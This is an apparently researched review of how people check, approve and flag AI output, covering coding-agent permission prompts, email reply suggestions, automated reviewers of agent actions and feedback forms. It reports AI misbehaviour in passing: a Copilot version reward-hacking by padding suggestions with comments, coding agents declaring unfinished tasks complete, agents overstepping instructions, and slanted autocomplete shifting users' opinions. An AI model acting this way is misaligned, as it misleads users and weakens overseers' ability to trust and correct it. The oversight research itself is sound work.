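Many bad suggestions look almost the same as good ones. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether students would notice the difference. They built Clover, an extension for a popular code editor that suggests one line of code at a time, which the user accepts by pressing the tab key. Occasionally, Clover inserted an attention check, a suggestion that contradicted what the student was trying to do. For example, a student who needed `count++`, which adds one to a counter, might see `count--`, which subtracts one.

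The analysis covered 55 students on an introductory programming course at Temple University, who had an hour to solve one standard exercise. Nobody had told them about the planted lines. A student failed a check by accepting a planted line unchanged, and passed by ignoring, editing or deleting it. Students who pressed tab for a larger share of suggestions tended to fail more checks. The correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together.

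Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts every planted one. The result is still informative. If the students had been good at spotting wrong lines, those who accepted often would have accepted many good suggestions and few bad ones, and the correlation would have been weak. Instead, how often a student accepted suggestions overall strongly predicted how often they accepted the bad ones.

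Response time was a much weaker guide. Students who took longer to respond failed somewhat fewer checks (a correlation of −0.26), but a long pause can mean careful reading, confusion or distraction, and an experienced programmer may reject a bad line in a second. Hutchison and colleagues concluded that no single measure captures whether somebody is thinking critically about suggestions.

Failing the checks was only weakly related to finishing the exercise, with a correlation of −0.17 between failed checks and the number of tests that the student's program passed. Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks, and the researchers suggested that some were accepting code quickly and then running the program to see whether it worked. That can be a sensible way to program, because running the program often reveals a wrong line, which the student can then remove. Someone writing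 an email can't test it this way before the recipient reads it.

The study covered one class doing one exercise for one hour. Nobody assigned students to accept more or fewer suggestions, so the study cannot show that accepting often causes inattention. Weak programmers might accept more suggestions and also notice less. Even without a causal link, a developer can use the correlation by treating acceptances from a user who accepts nearly everything as weak evidence that any particular suggestion was good.

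### Designs that make people check

If people approve AI output out of habit, designers can try to break the habit with cognitive forcing functions, features that make people pause before deciding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make professionals stop before an important decision. In AI software, such a feature might delay a suggestion, hide it until the user asks for it, or require a reason for accepting it.

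In the best-known test, a controlled experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied overreliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Forcing functions reduced overreliance more than the usual approach of displaying an explanation beside the suggestion. But participants often found the most effective designs the most frustrating or complicated. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the benefit also varied from person to person. The frustration is hard to remove because forcing functions work by blocking the quickest route through the task.

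*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only when the explanation made checking easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting the AI. This suggests a test for any explanation in a permission prompt. A paragraph on the agent's reasons for running a command gives the user more to read and may not help, whereas "This will permanently delete 40 customer records" might help because the user can judge it at once.

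The catch rate alone is a poor measure of success for these designs, because a user who rejects every suggestion catches every bad one. Suppose 10 suggestions in 100 are flawed, and a new rule raises the catch rate from 50% to 80%. The rule stops three more bad suggestions, but if it also makes users reject a third of the 90 good ones, they lose 30 useful suggestions. That trade is reasonable when a bad suggestion could wipe a database, but not when it would only sound clumsy. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a randomised classroom experiment designed to address this problem. It tests whether having to justify a decision helps students tell sound writing suggestions from flawed ones, using AI feedback that the researchers deliberately made uneven in quality.

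*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if reviewers must give a reason every time, experienced ones may learn to type meaningless text, even while the average result in an experiment improves. Someone facing a fiftieth permission prompt would probably type "ok" as readily as click it. The same work argues for adding friction only where people rely too much on the output and the stakes are high. It adds that a forcing function, such as a required reason, may leave people with less time to think about the most serious cases if their deadline is already impossible.

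In email, targeted friction might mean adding an extra step before a user sends a suggested reply to a message about a death, but not before they send "See you at three". The software would first have to recognise which messages are sensitive. These studies are also about wrong advice and flawed suggestions, whereas noticing that a reply is hurtful may depend less on effort than on knowing the recipient. If so, a pause would help some users and only delay others.

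### One suggestion, three or six

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) studied how many alternatives a product should offer. They asked 156 people to write four emails each, with zero, one, three or six suggestions shown at a time. The suggestions were phrases of up to four words from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained further on business email. They varied the order of the tasks so that practice would not favour any one condition.

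| Suggestions shown | Time per email | Time to choose one | Lists with an accepted phrase | Accepted phrases later edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 s | – | – | – |
| 1 | 188 s | 2.4 s | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 209 s | 4.0 s | 15% | 20% |
| 6 | 247 s | 5.5 s | 19% | 18% |

More suggestions helped people find a phrase they could use, and they edited it less often afterwards, but choosing slowed them down. An email took almost a minute longer with six suggestions than with one, and each extra suggestion added about 0.6 seconds to the time people took to choose. Emails took slightly less time with one suggestion than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three suggestions were "just right" according to 62% of participants, compared with 44% for six and 34% for one.

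Showing more suggestions increased acceptance far less than it would have if each phrase had an independent 10% chance of being accepted. In that case, people would have accepted something from 27% of the lists of three and 47% of the lists of six, but they did so from only 15% and 19%. One likely reason is that the software showed its most probable phrases without trying to make them different, and a few participants asked for more variety in meaning. Another is that people often kept typing without looking at the list. Either way, moving from three suggestions to six would probably bring only a small benefit in a product.

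Position also affected people's choices. In lists of six, they chose the top phrase 5.8% of the time and each of the bottom two 1.6%. Placing the most doubtful phrases last would probably lead people to accept fewer of them, even if nobody checked more carefully. It would help less when someone reads the whole list and finds the last phrase offensive.

People with English as a foreign language accepted a suggestion from 17% of lists, compared with 12% for native speakers. Buschek and colleagues suggested that these writers may either find the suggestions more helpful or find it harder to spot problems in them. If the second explanation is right, the acceptance step gives the least protection to the people who use suggestions most.

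The suggestions also changed what people wrote. In birthday messages, phrases containing "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions. Stock phrases like "hope you are doing well" were several times more common with suggestions. Such phrases aren't inappropriate, but they made warm personal messages read more like office correspondence, and the writers apparently accepted them without much resistance.

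The experiment did not measure how alternatives affect whether users catch bad output. At least two participants saw inappropriate words, even though the model had been trained on business email, but the researchers did not deliberately insert such words or count how many of them people accepted. It is therefore unclear whether six suggestions make users more selective, because they have something to compare, or less careful, because they have more to read.

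### Single sentences or whole replies

Designers can also vary how much text the user approves at once. Zindulka and colleagues compared three ways of replying to email on a phone: typing by hand, replying sentence by sentence in an interface they designed, and having a language model write the whole reply. Each of the 126 participants used all three. Each email came with a briefing on what the reply had to contain, such as agreement to a price.

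| | By hand | Sentence by sentence | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 3.2 min | 2.95 min | 2.03 min |
| Average keystrokes | 322 | 175 | 147 |
| Average length, characters | 303 | 483 | 536 |
| Similarity between people's emails | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Emails missing a key point | 13% | 23% | 18% |

AI-written whole replies saved more than a minute per email. They were also much longer than what people wrote by hand, and different people's emails became more similar in meaning. Participants rated both AI designs as faster and more helpful than typing, but felt less in control of the content. Only five of the 126 participants preferred to write without AI. The rest split almost evenly between the two AI designs, and those who preferred answering sentence by sentence were more likely to mention control.

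More control did not lead to more accurate emails. The sentence-by-sentence design produced significantly more emails that lacked a key point from the briefing than either of the other designs, although one might expect people to check a sentence more thoroughly than a page. This may be because participants answered the sentences they had tapped on and overlooked a point that was not a reply to any sentence. The interface also let them generate a complete message at the end, which they did for about three-quarters of the emails, so the design did not test the approval of small pieces of text in isolation.

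Participants sent 77.8% of the whole replies without editing them. The drafts were often good, which could explain this. The clearest evidence of poor checking comes from 83 emails, across both AI designs, for which participants had given the model no information. The model received only the incoming message, so it had no access to the briefing's requirements. Participants sent 49% of these emails without a key point.

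When people asked for a whole reply without giving instructions, they rejected the first draft and requested another about half of the time, compared with 23% when they had given instructions. The next draft could still be incomplete. The researchers read all the emails and found no nonsense, and they judged that most of the incomplete ones would have been believable. The AI-written emails also had about half as many language errors per character as the handwritten ones. A missing fact is easy to overlook in a fluent, polite message, and the same may be true of a polite remark that is wrong for the recipient.

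Zindulka and colleagues did not measure inappropriate output either, so their study does not show how often users catch insults or tactless remarks. They found that an acceptance step can let unhelpful omissions through, such as an email without the agreed price, and that a finer-grained version of the step does not necessarily do better. People who wrote by hand also missed key points.

### When a suggestion changes the user's mind

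All these designs assume that users judge the output for themselves and that the output doesn't influence their judgement. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in one group that social media is good for society and in the other that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing.

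Separate judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this, because the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect remained, at roughly half the size, among people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

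Participants wrote 63% of the sentences entirely by themselves, and 11.5% were the assistant's suggestions accepted in full. The remaining quarter mixed participants' words with the assistant's. About one participant in four accepted nothing. People whose views matched the assistant's accepted more than people who disagreed with it, so the acceptance step filtered out some unwanted opinions.

After the writing task, the participants answered a survey about their own views. Among those who had written without help, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. The effects are small by the usual statistical standards and less than half the size of the effect on the writing, but they appeared after a few minutes of using an autocomplete feature.

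Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those it agreed with thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. More than half of the people it disagreed with still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Users who don't notice a slant have no reason to reject or flag it.

The researchers deliberately made the slant strong and chose a topic on which few people have fixed opinions, so an ordinary assistant might have a smaller effect. They surveyed participants shortly after the writing, so we don't know how long the change lasted. They asked about participants' earlier views only at the end, when the assistant might already have influenced the answers. They also could not determine how the influence worked. Reading an argument may be enough to change people's views, or people may come to believe what they have just written. If reading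 is enough, rejecting the suggestion does not undo the effect.

Later work found similar results on more divisive questions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 people in all, in which participants' attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete. Mor Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations". The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

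Insults are easier to notice than bias, and none of these experiments tested whether people come to tolerate offensive suggestions after seeing many of them. But for biased output, the results weaken the case for treating users' acceptance of suggestions as an independent check. If an assistant persuades some of its users and they then accept more of its suggestions, the developer will record rising approval, part of which came from the assistant's own influence. A system that learns from those records will produce more of the same opinion.

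## What usage records show about approvals and flags

In the experiments, researchers planted faults and counted who noticed them. Usage records cover far more people doing their own work, and researchers can use them to follow one programmer through hundreds of sessions. But researchers didn't plant the faults in this work, so they don't know where all of them are. A log can show that a user accepted a suggested reply and sent it four seconds later. Somebody has to read the reply, and ideally ask the recipient about it, to find out whether it was appropriate.

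Researchers usually look for signs of trouble in what the user did next. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents, and counted a problem only if the programmer objected in the conversation. Their count therefore misses cases where a programmer silently threw the code away or repaired it by hand. A language model read the sessions and reported 29,896 problems, but a second pass that checked them against the quoted evidence kept only 16,118. One recurring mistake was to report behaviour as a problem when the programmer had not minded it.

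Users often give no sign that an answer has failed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. Part of the reason is that in 63% of the conversations the user sent a single message and never replied to the answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign fell to 50%. The researchers left out sexually explicit and adversarial conversations, where inappropriate output is probably most common, so their figures describe failures in general.

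### Approving almost everything

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Yet users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

People may have stopped looking at permission prompts, and their settings support this reading. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing permission for Bash, the program through which the agent runs text commands. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that started an interpreter such as Python. In practice, allowing an interpreter permits almost everything, because a Python program can delete or upload files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

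Users may instead approve nearly everything because nearly everything is safe. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate model that judges those requests in place of the user. It approved 99.1% of them in OpenAI's own traffic, but denied 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Since an automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approves 99% of requests, an approval rate of 97% isn't proof that users are careless, although the two products require approval for different things.

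In fact, an approval rate can say very little about vigilance when danger is rare. Let $\delta$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $r$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of harmless requests that users reject anyway. Then

$$\text{rejection rate}=\delta r+(1-\delta)f$$

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and users reject 3% of all requests. Users who catch every dangerous request would also reject 2.9% of the harmless ones, while users who catch none would reject 3.0% of the harmless ones. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether users catch dangerous requests. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands did measure $r$, which was 13.6% for the testers.

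The two readings are also compatible, since a long run of safe requests teaches people to click without reading. The 39% for plans shows that users can disagree with the same product. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command. It is in ordinary language, and a user can turn it down for reasons unrelated to danger, such as when it is too ambitious or a better idea has come up.

Standing permissions are stronger evidence than the 97% because users give approval in advance, as they do with the custom rules for OpenAI's dots. Even at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" of users who allowed all commands beginning with "python". But some of these users may have been working on a disposable machine with nothing important on it, which can't be seen from their settings.

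Experienced users seem to check an agent's work at a later point. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (a request and the work that follows it) in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with harm. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

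In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them, and found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. But checking the work afterwards is harder when the agent misreports what it did. This happened in 22.6% of the problems that Tang and colleagues identified, for example when the agent declared an unfinished task complete.

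### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions in which users approved actions themselves with sessions in auto mode, where the automated check decides. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file had a severity of 0, and deleting rows from a live database had a severity of 7. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

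Manual approval evidently let some serious harm through in real work. Whether auto mode is safer is much less clear, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones would be 72, so auto mode would have the lower percentage but slightly more harmful sessions. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode's advantage would be real. Anthropic reports neither the number of flagged sessions nor the flagging rate.

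Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Someone working on a live database might prefer to approve each step, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group. But auto mode encourages longer sessions, which leave more time for something to go wrong. It is also unclear how many of the harmful manual sessions involved a standing permission, which may have let the harmful action run without a prompt.

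The grading could also be biased in favour of auto mode. If the model that graded the sessions misses the same kinds of harm as the model that checks the actions, it will miss the harm that the check failed to block.

The test set that Anthropic used for an earlier version of the check has a similar problem, because it could not include actions that nobody noticed. It consisted of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and in each case an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. This version of the check missed 17% of them, or about nine. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. Anthropic conceded that for people who already review every action carefully, the change is "arguably a regression".

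Anthropic apparently considered such people rare enough to go ahead. On October 22, 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. However, the published figures come only from Claude Code. None of the tests that Anthropic describes measured the ability to judge whether an email will humiliate a colleague, which is a different kind of judgement from spotting a destructive command.

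In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would have needed the user's approval without a reviewing model. The model approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and asked the user about the other three.

### What an acceptance rate rewards

GitHub tried to improve the original Copilot's suggestions by training the model to maximise the share that users accepted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company then realised that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

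Acceptance rate can favor short suggestions over longer ones that save more typing. In a hypothetical comparison, one model offers 100 suggestions of ten characters each and programmers accept 40, which saves 400 characters of typing. Another offers 100 suggestions of sixty characters each and programmers accept 25, which saves 1,500. The first model has a much higher acceptance rate but saves only about a quarter as much typing. Mozannar and colleagues ran into the same bias when predicted acceptance led them to single-token code fragments.

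GitHub now also measures "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that users accept and keep in their code. It combines this with other measures, including acceptance, speed and how often suggestions appear. It releases a new model only after an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions. A newer Copilot model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

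When trained on the new goals, an early version learned to pad its suggestions with comments, the explanatory notes in code that the computer ignores. This is reward hacking, or raising the measured score through behaviour the designers did not want. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

Retention is a better measure than acceptance because it gives users time to change their minds, but it still depends on whether they check the output. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the code programmers saved. The figure was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code and 55.9% where programmer and agent both contributed. The higher figure could mean that the agent did better work or that the user checked less. An automated security scan found that the agent-written code introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand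 lines, about three times the rate in the shared sessions. This points to less checking, but it is suggestive at most because the projects may have differed in other ways. Judged by retention alone, the less secure code would have seemed more successful. A tactless reply that the user sent without noticing the problem would also count as fully retained.

### How many bad messages users flag

Chatbots usually have no accept button, so developers rely more on ratings, which few people give. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 Google programmers used a coding chat tool over nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers then had a language model judge the tone of each follow-up message as implicit feedback. It detected satisfaction or annoyance in about 8% of turns, and its judgments agreed with human labels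 in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. But a message such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" is a complaint about a useless answer, and neither method was designed to identify offensive ones.

The most detailed public record of users flagging messages as inappropriate comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason: inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or other. Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, then used the data to train a successor (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

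Participation was high, with 31% of users giving some feedback. They used it mainly to say that a message was good or made no sense, and flagged only about 0.1% of the bot's messages as inappropriate. Xu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages, with each rating decided by a majority of three people. The crowdworkers found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, but they rated as good 45.8% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate.

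These figures allow an estimate of how much inappropriate output the flags revealed. The paper reports that 0.1007% of messages were flagged, but its count of 2,272 flags among 2,762,243 messages gives 0.08%. The table uses both percentages.

| Per million bot messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate, according to crowdworkers | 11,000 |
| Flagged as inappropriate by users | 800–1,000 |
| Flagged, and bad according to crowdworkers | 450–550 |

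Users therefore flagged at most 4 to 5% of the inappropriate messages. The true share is probably lower, because crowdworkers may have rated some of the 450 to 550 flagged messages bad for another reason, such as being off topic. The estimate of 11,000 inappropriate messages comes from a sample of roughly 6,000 bot messages, and sampling error could make it about a quarter too high or too low. Even with that error, users left the great majority of inappropriate messages unflagged.

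The average covers conversations that differ greatly. Xu and colleagues separated out "adversarial" conversations, in which a safety filter had marked more than 5% of the messages as unsafe, often because people were provoking the bot or being abusive. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in these conversations, four times the 0.59% in ordinary ones. Yet users flagged almost the same share of messages in both, about 0.1%. By the same calculation, users flagged at most about 9% of inappropriate messages in ordinary conversations and 2% in adversarial ones, where people trying to provoke such messages had little reason to report them.

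Some of the 45.8% will have been mistakes or mischief, but others will have been fair complaints overruled by majority vote. The crowdworkers were strangers reading somebody else's conversation, and a remark can hurt one person and seem harmless to three others. A developer who discards every flag that reviewers disagree with will lose the fair complaints too. In a personal filter, at least, the user's own verdict ought to be enough.

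Flagged messages are still a good place to look for bad output. A reviewer reading 1,000 random messages would expect to find about 11 inappropriate ones, while crowdworkers would rate about 540 of 1,000 flagged messages bad. But the number of flags is not a reliable measure of how much inappropriate output there is. If flags fell by half, the bot might have improved, or users might have grown tired of reporting.

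BlenderBot 3 was weak by current standards, and today's assistants produce fewer crude insults. But more recent ratings suggest that users may reward some subtler harms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It used a model to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution fantasy or dictating what to write to a former partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

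Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so users may have liked something else in it. But ratings also varied with whether the user had noticed the harm. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its moral verdict in ways that went against their own values, often with signs of regret, gave far fewer.

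## Surveys and inspections of how people check and report

Usage records show that most users don't flag inappropriate messages, but not why. Users may have missed the problem, thought a report would be pointless, or failed to find the button. Researchers have therefore asked people what they do and examined the feedback forms in popular products.

### What people say about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The researchers work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Their sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Seventy percent of respondents thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does.

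Respondents then answered an open question about whether, why and how they check the results. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

The gap between this result and Anthropic's experiment, in which testers rejected only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, may be smaller than it looks. Somebody who checks "sometimes" accepts other outputs unread, and a person can check an output and still miss what is wrong with it. If, to use invented numbers, three-quarters of users check half of what they receive and notice 70% of the bad outputs they check, the overall catch rate is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 26%. People also tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so the real figures could be lower.

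A quarter of the answers mentioned comparing the output with other sources. People searched the web, followed the links in the AI's answer or asked somebody who knew the subject. These are sensible ways to check facts, but an employee can't use a web search to find out whether "It was terrible" will offend a particular supervisor. Some respondents said they read the output for tone and appropriateness, though Kelley and colleagues don't report how many. The survey's list of mistakes covered wrong facts, inventions, disagreement with experts, typing errors and ignored instructions, but not inappropriate output, so the survey is mainly evidence about accuracy.

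The reasons people gave are more useful for the email case. Many check when the work matters, when they are responsible for it, or when a mistake would embarrass them in front of a client or colleagues. An employee writing to a supervisor has all of these reasons. But 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues pointed out that if the only errors in an output are hard to spot, nothing prompts a user with this habit to look for them.

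People who didn't check said that their tasks were trivial, that checking would waste the time they had saved, or that they had come to trust the tool. One had checked at first and stopped after using AI for longer. Respondents who found generative AI very or extremely useful had about a quarter of the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, compared with those who found it useless. They may use it for things it does well, but the people who value these tools most are still the least likely to watch for bad output.

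Survey respondents also highlighted phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in the small warnings that products display beside their output. "AI can make mistakes" received 1.5 favourable marks for every unfavourable one, and "Verify the results" received four. Respondents also liked being told that their feedback would improve the product. Some wanted to know how to verify the results quickly, which neither warning explains. The marks show which phrases respondents preferred, but nobody measured whether either warning made people check.

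### What ChatGPT's form made easy

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) studied the next step, when a user who has noticed something tells the developer. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. At the time, users could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and could then add a comment. They could also ask for a second answer and say whether it was better.

The researchers recruited partly through AI forums and screened other candidates with questions about giving feedback, so the sample was far keener than the public. 76% of respondents had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 63% had compared a second answer with the first, but only 29% had written a comment. More than half of those who used the buttons claimed to do so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, which is far higher than the rate in usage records.

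Written comments matter most for a socially inappropriate reply, because a thumbs-down can't explain what was wrong. The 152 people who had written comments most often wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product or report a fault. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least common motive listed. Yet OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful output when it launched ChatGPT, and had run a competition for them with prizes of $500 in credits.

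Cooper and Zafiroglu blamed the design. The interface made quick individual ratings easy, but gave users no way to discuss an output, complain as a group, or revise a rating after sending it. Only the person who had prompted ChatGPT could rate its answer. A similar limit in an email assistant would shut out the supervisor, who receives "It was terrible" but has no button to report it. Users also couldn't report a harm that appears only across many answers, because each rating covered a single answer.

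These are real limits, but the survey can't show that the form's design caused people to write about performance, because nobody tried a different form for comparison. In 2023, ChatGPT users probably came across wrong answers far more often than offensive ones, and would have complained about them more on any form. The form also had a checkbox for harmful output, so people could report harm if they wanted to.

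The survey better supports two simpler explanations for why users don't give feedback. Among 78 respondents who had not used the feedback features, the most common reason, given by about a third, was that they didn't know about them. Of the 152 who had written comments, only 11% had heard back from OpenAI, though most of those were satisfied with the response.

### Buttons and forms in 40 products

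The most thorough inspection of feedback forms is *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay. It covered 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google's search summaries and Amazon's shopping assistant. As of March 2025, eight of them had no way to give feedback on the AI feature, including the AI assistant of the review site Yelp.

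The team recorded how feedback worked in the other 32. They asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each to judge three products against 11 criteria, such as whether users could easily find the button. Finally, they built a clickable prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users in hour-long video interviews. Each participant watched a recording of an AI feature, imagined a problem with it, such as an offensive or inaccurate response, and showed the interviewer how they would report it to eBay.

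Participants recognised the thumbs icons and readily used them for an unhelpful answer. But when the imagined problem was serious, some looked instead for a "report" option in a menu or for customer support, because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. Others wanted to complain to the chatbot itself. A flag icon beside the thumbs didn't solve this, since some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. A developer who counts only thumbs-down votes may therefore miss the most serious complaints.

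Every form let users report poor quality, such as an irrelevant or inaccurate answer. Only some forms had options for harm, bias or offensive content, and a few products hid these a level down or put them in a separate reporting process. Legal complaints, which include some of the most serious problems, usually took the most steps. Users who can't find a suitable option may conclude that the company doesn't want to hear about offensive output.

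It was often unclear what a vote applied to. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, participants disagreed about whether they were rating that item or the whole feature. This matters a great deal if the developer trains on the votes. For example, an email assistant might show "It was amazing!", "Got it!" and "It was terrible" with one pair of thumbs below them, and an employee might press thumbs-down because of the last one. If the developer counts the vote against all three, "Got it!" is wrongly marked as bad.

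Most of the forms also didn't tell users whether their feedback would change their own results or help train the model for everyone, who would read it, or how much of the conversation would be sent with it. Where there was an explanation, it usually appeared only after the user had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and in some products the vote had already been sent by then. "Learn more" links tended to lead to long general policies.

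Giving feedback was harder on phones. Some products hid the feedback option behind a long press, and some accepted feedback on the website but not in the mobile version.

The wording of the options needed more work than one might expect. ChatGPT-style labels such as "Being lazy" puzzled the evaluators, and the prototype's own labels had problems too:

| Option tested | What participants did or thought | What Frik and colleagues suggest |
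|---|---|---|
| "Stereotyping or bias" | Those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate" | "Offensive or biased" |
| "Harmful or unsafe" | Thought mainly of physical danger when they read "unsafe" | "Inappropriate or harmful" |
| "Legal or copyright issue" and "Privacy issue" | Doubted that they could judge | "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue" |
| "Not what I was looking for" | Found it vague, and a thumbs-down already covers it | Something specific, such as "Left out important info" |

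Combining bias and offence in one category makes the choice easier for users, but it makes their reports less informative for the developer. A reply that assumes a doctor is a man would be in the same category as one that insults the doctor, and only a written comment could distinguish them.

### Reporting "It was terrible"

Frik and colleagues turned their findings into a model form. In the case of the supervisor's presentation, it would work roughly as follows.

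The employee sees the three suggested replies with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below them and a bold label, "Share feedback". Ideally, each reply would have its own pair of buttons, but a phone may not have room for three pairs, so the form can instead ask which reply the feedback is about. A menu also contains "Report a problem" for users who think a thumbs-down is too mild.

Pressing thumbs-down opens a short form that names the feature, so the employee knows the complaint is about suggested replies, not the email app. The form then lists six to eight options, with an instruction to choose all that apply. The instruction is necessary because most participants either didn't realise they could choose several or weren't sure. The last option is "Other", for problems the list doesn't cover. The employee picks "Inappropriate or harmful".

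Next is a comment box, where the employee can write, "My boss asked what I thought of her talk." For this kind of fault, the comment is the most valuable part of the form, because the reviewer can learn from it what the question was. But everything after the thumb is optional, and the "Send" button works from the start. Frik and colleagues reasoned that a vote without a comment is better than no vote, and that people who think they must explain may leave without sending anything.

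Beside the button, a brief notice and a link explain who will see the feedback and how the company will use it. Most participants thought it useful for eBay to receive a record of the session as well. Sharing a record is more delicate in email, because it would include a message that the supervisor hasn't agreed to share. An assistant could ask the employee to approve including the message, or send only a description such as "question from a manager". Either would give the reviewer some of the missing context, although including the message would still disclose somebody else's mail.

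After the employee presses "Send", the thumb fills with colour and a short thank-you message appears. For five to ten seconds, the employee can withdraw the feedback with an "Unsend" link. Some participants thought this would be useful after sending a complaint in anger, but many didn't notice the link until the interviewer pointed it out.

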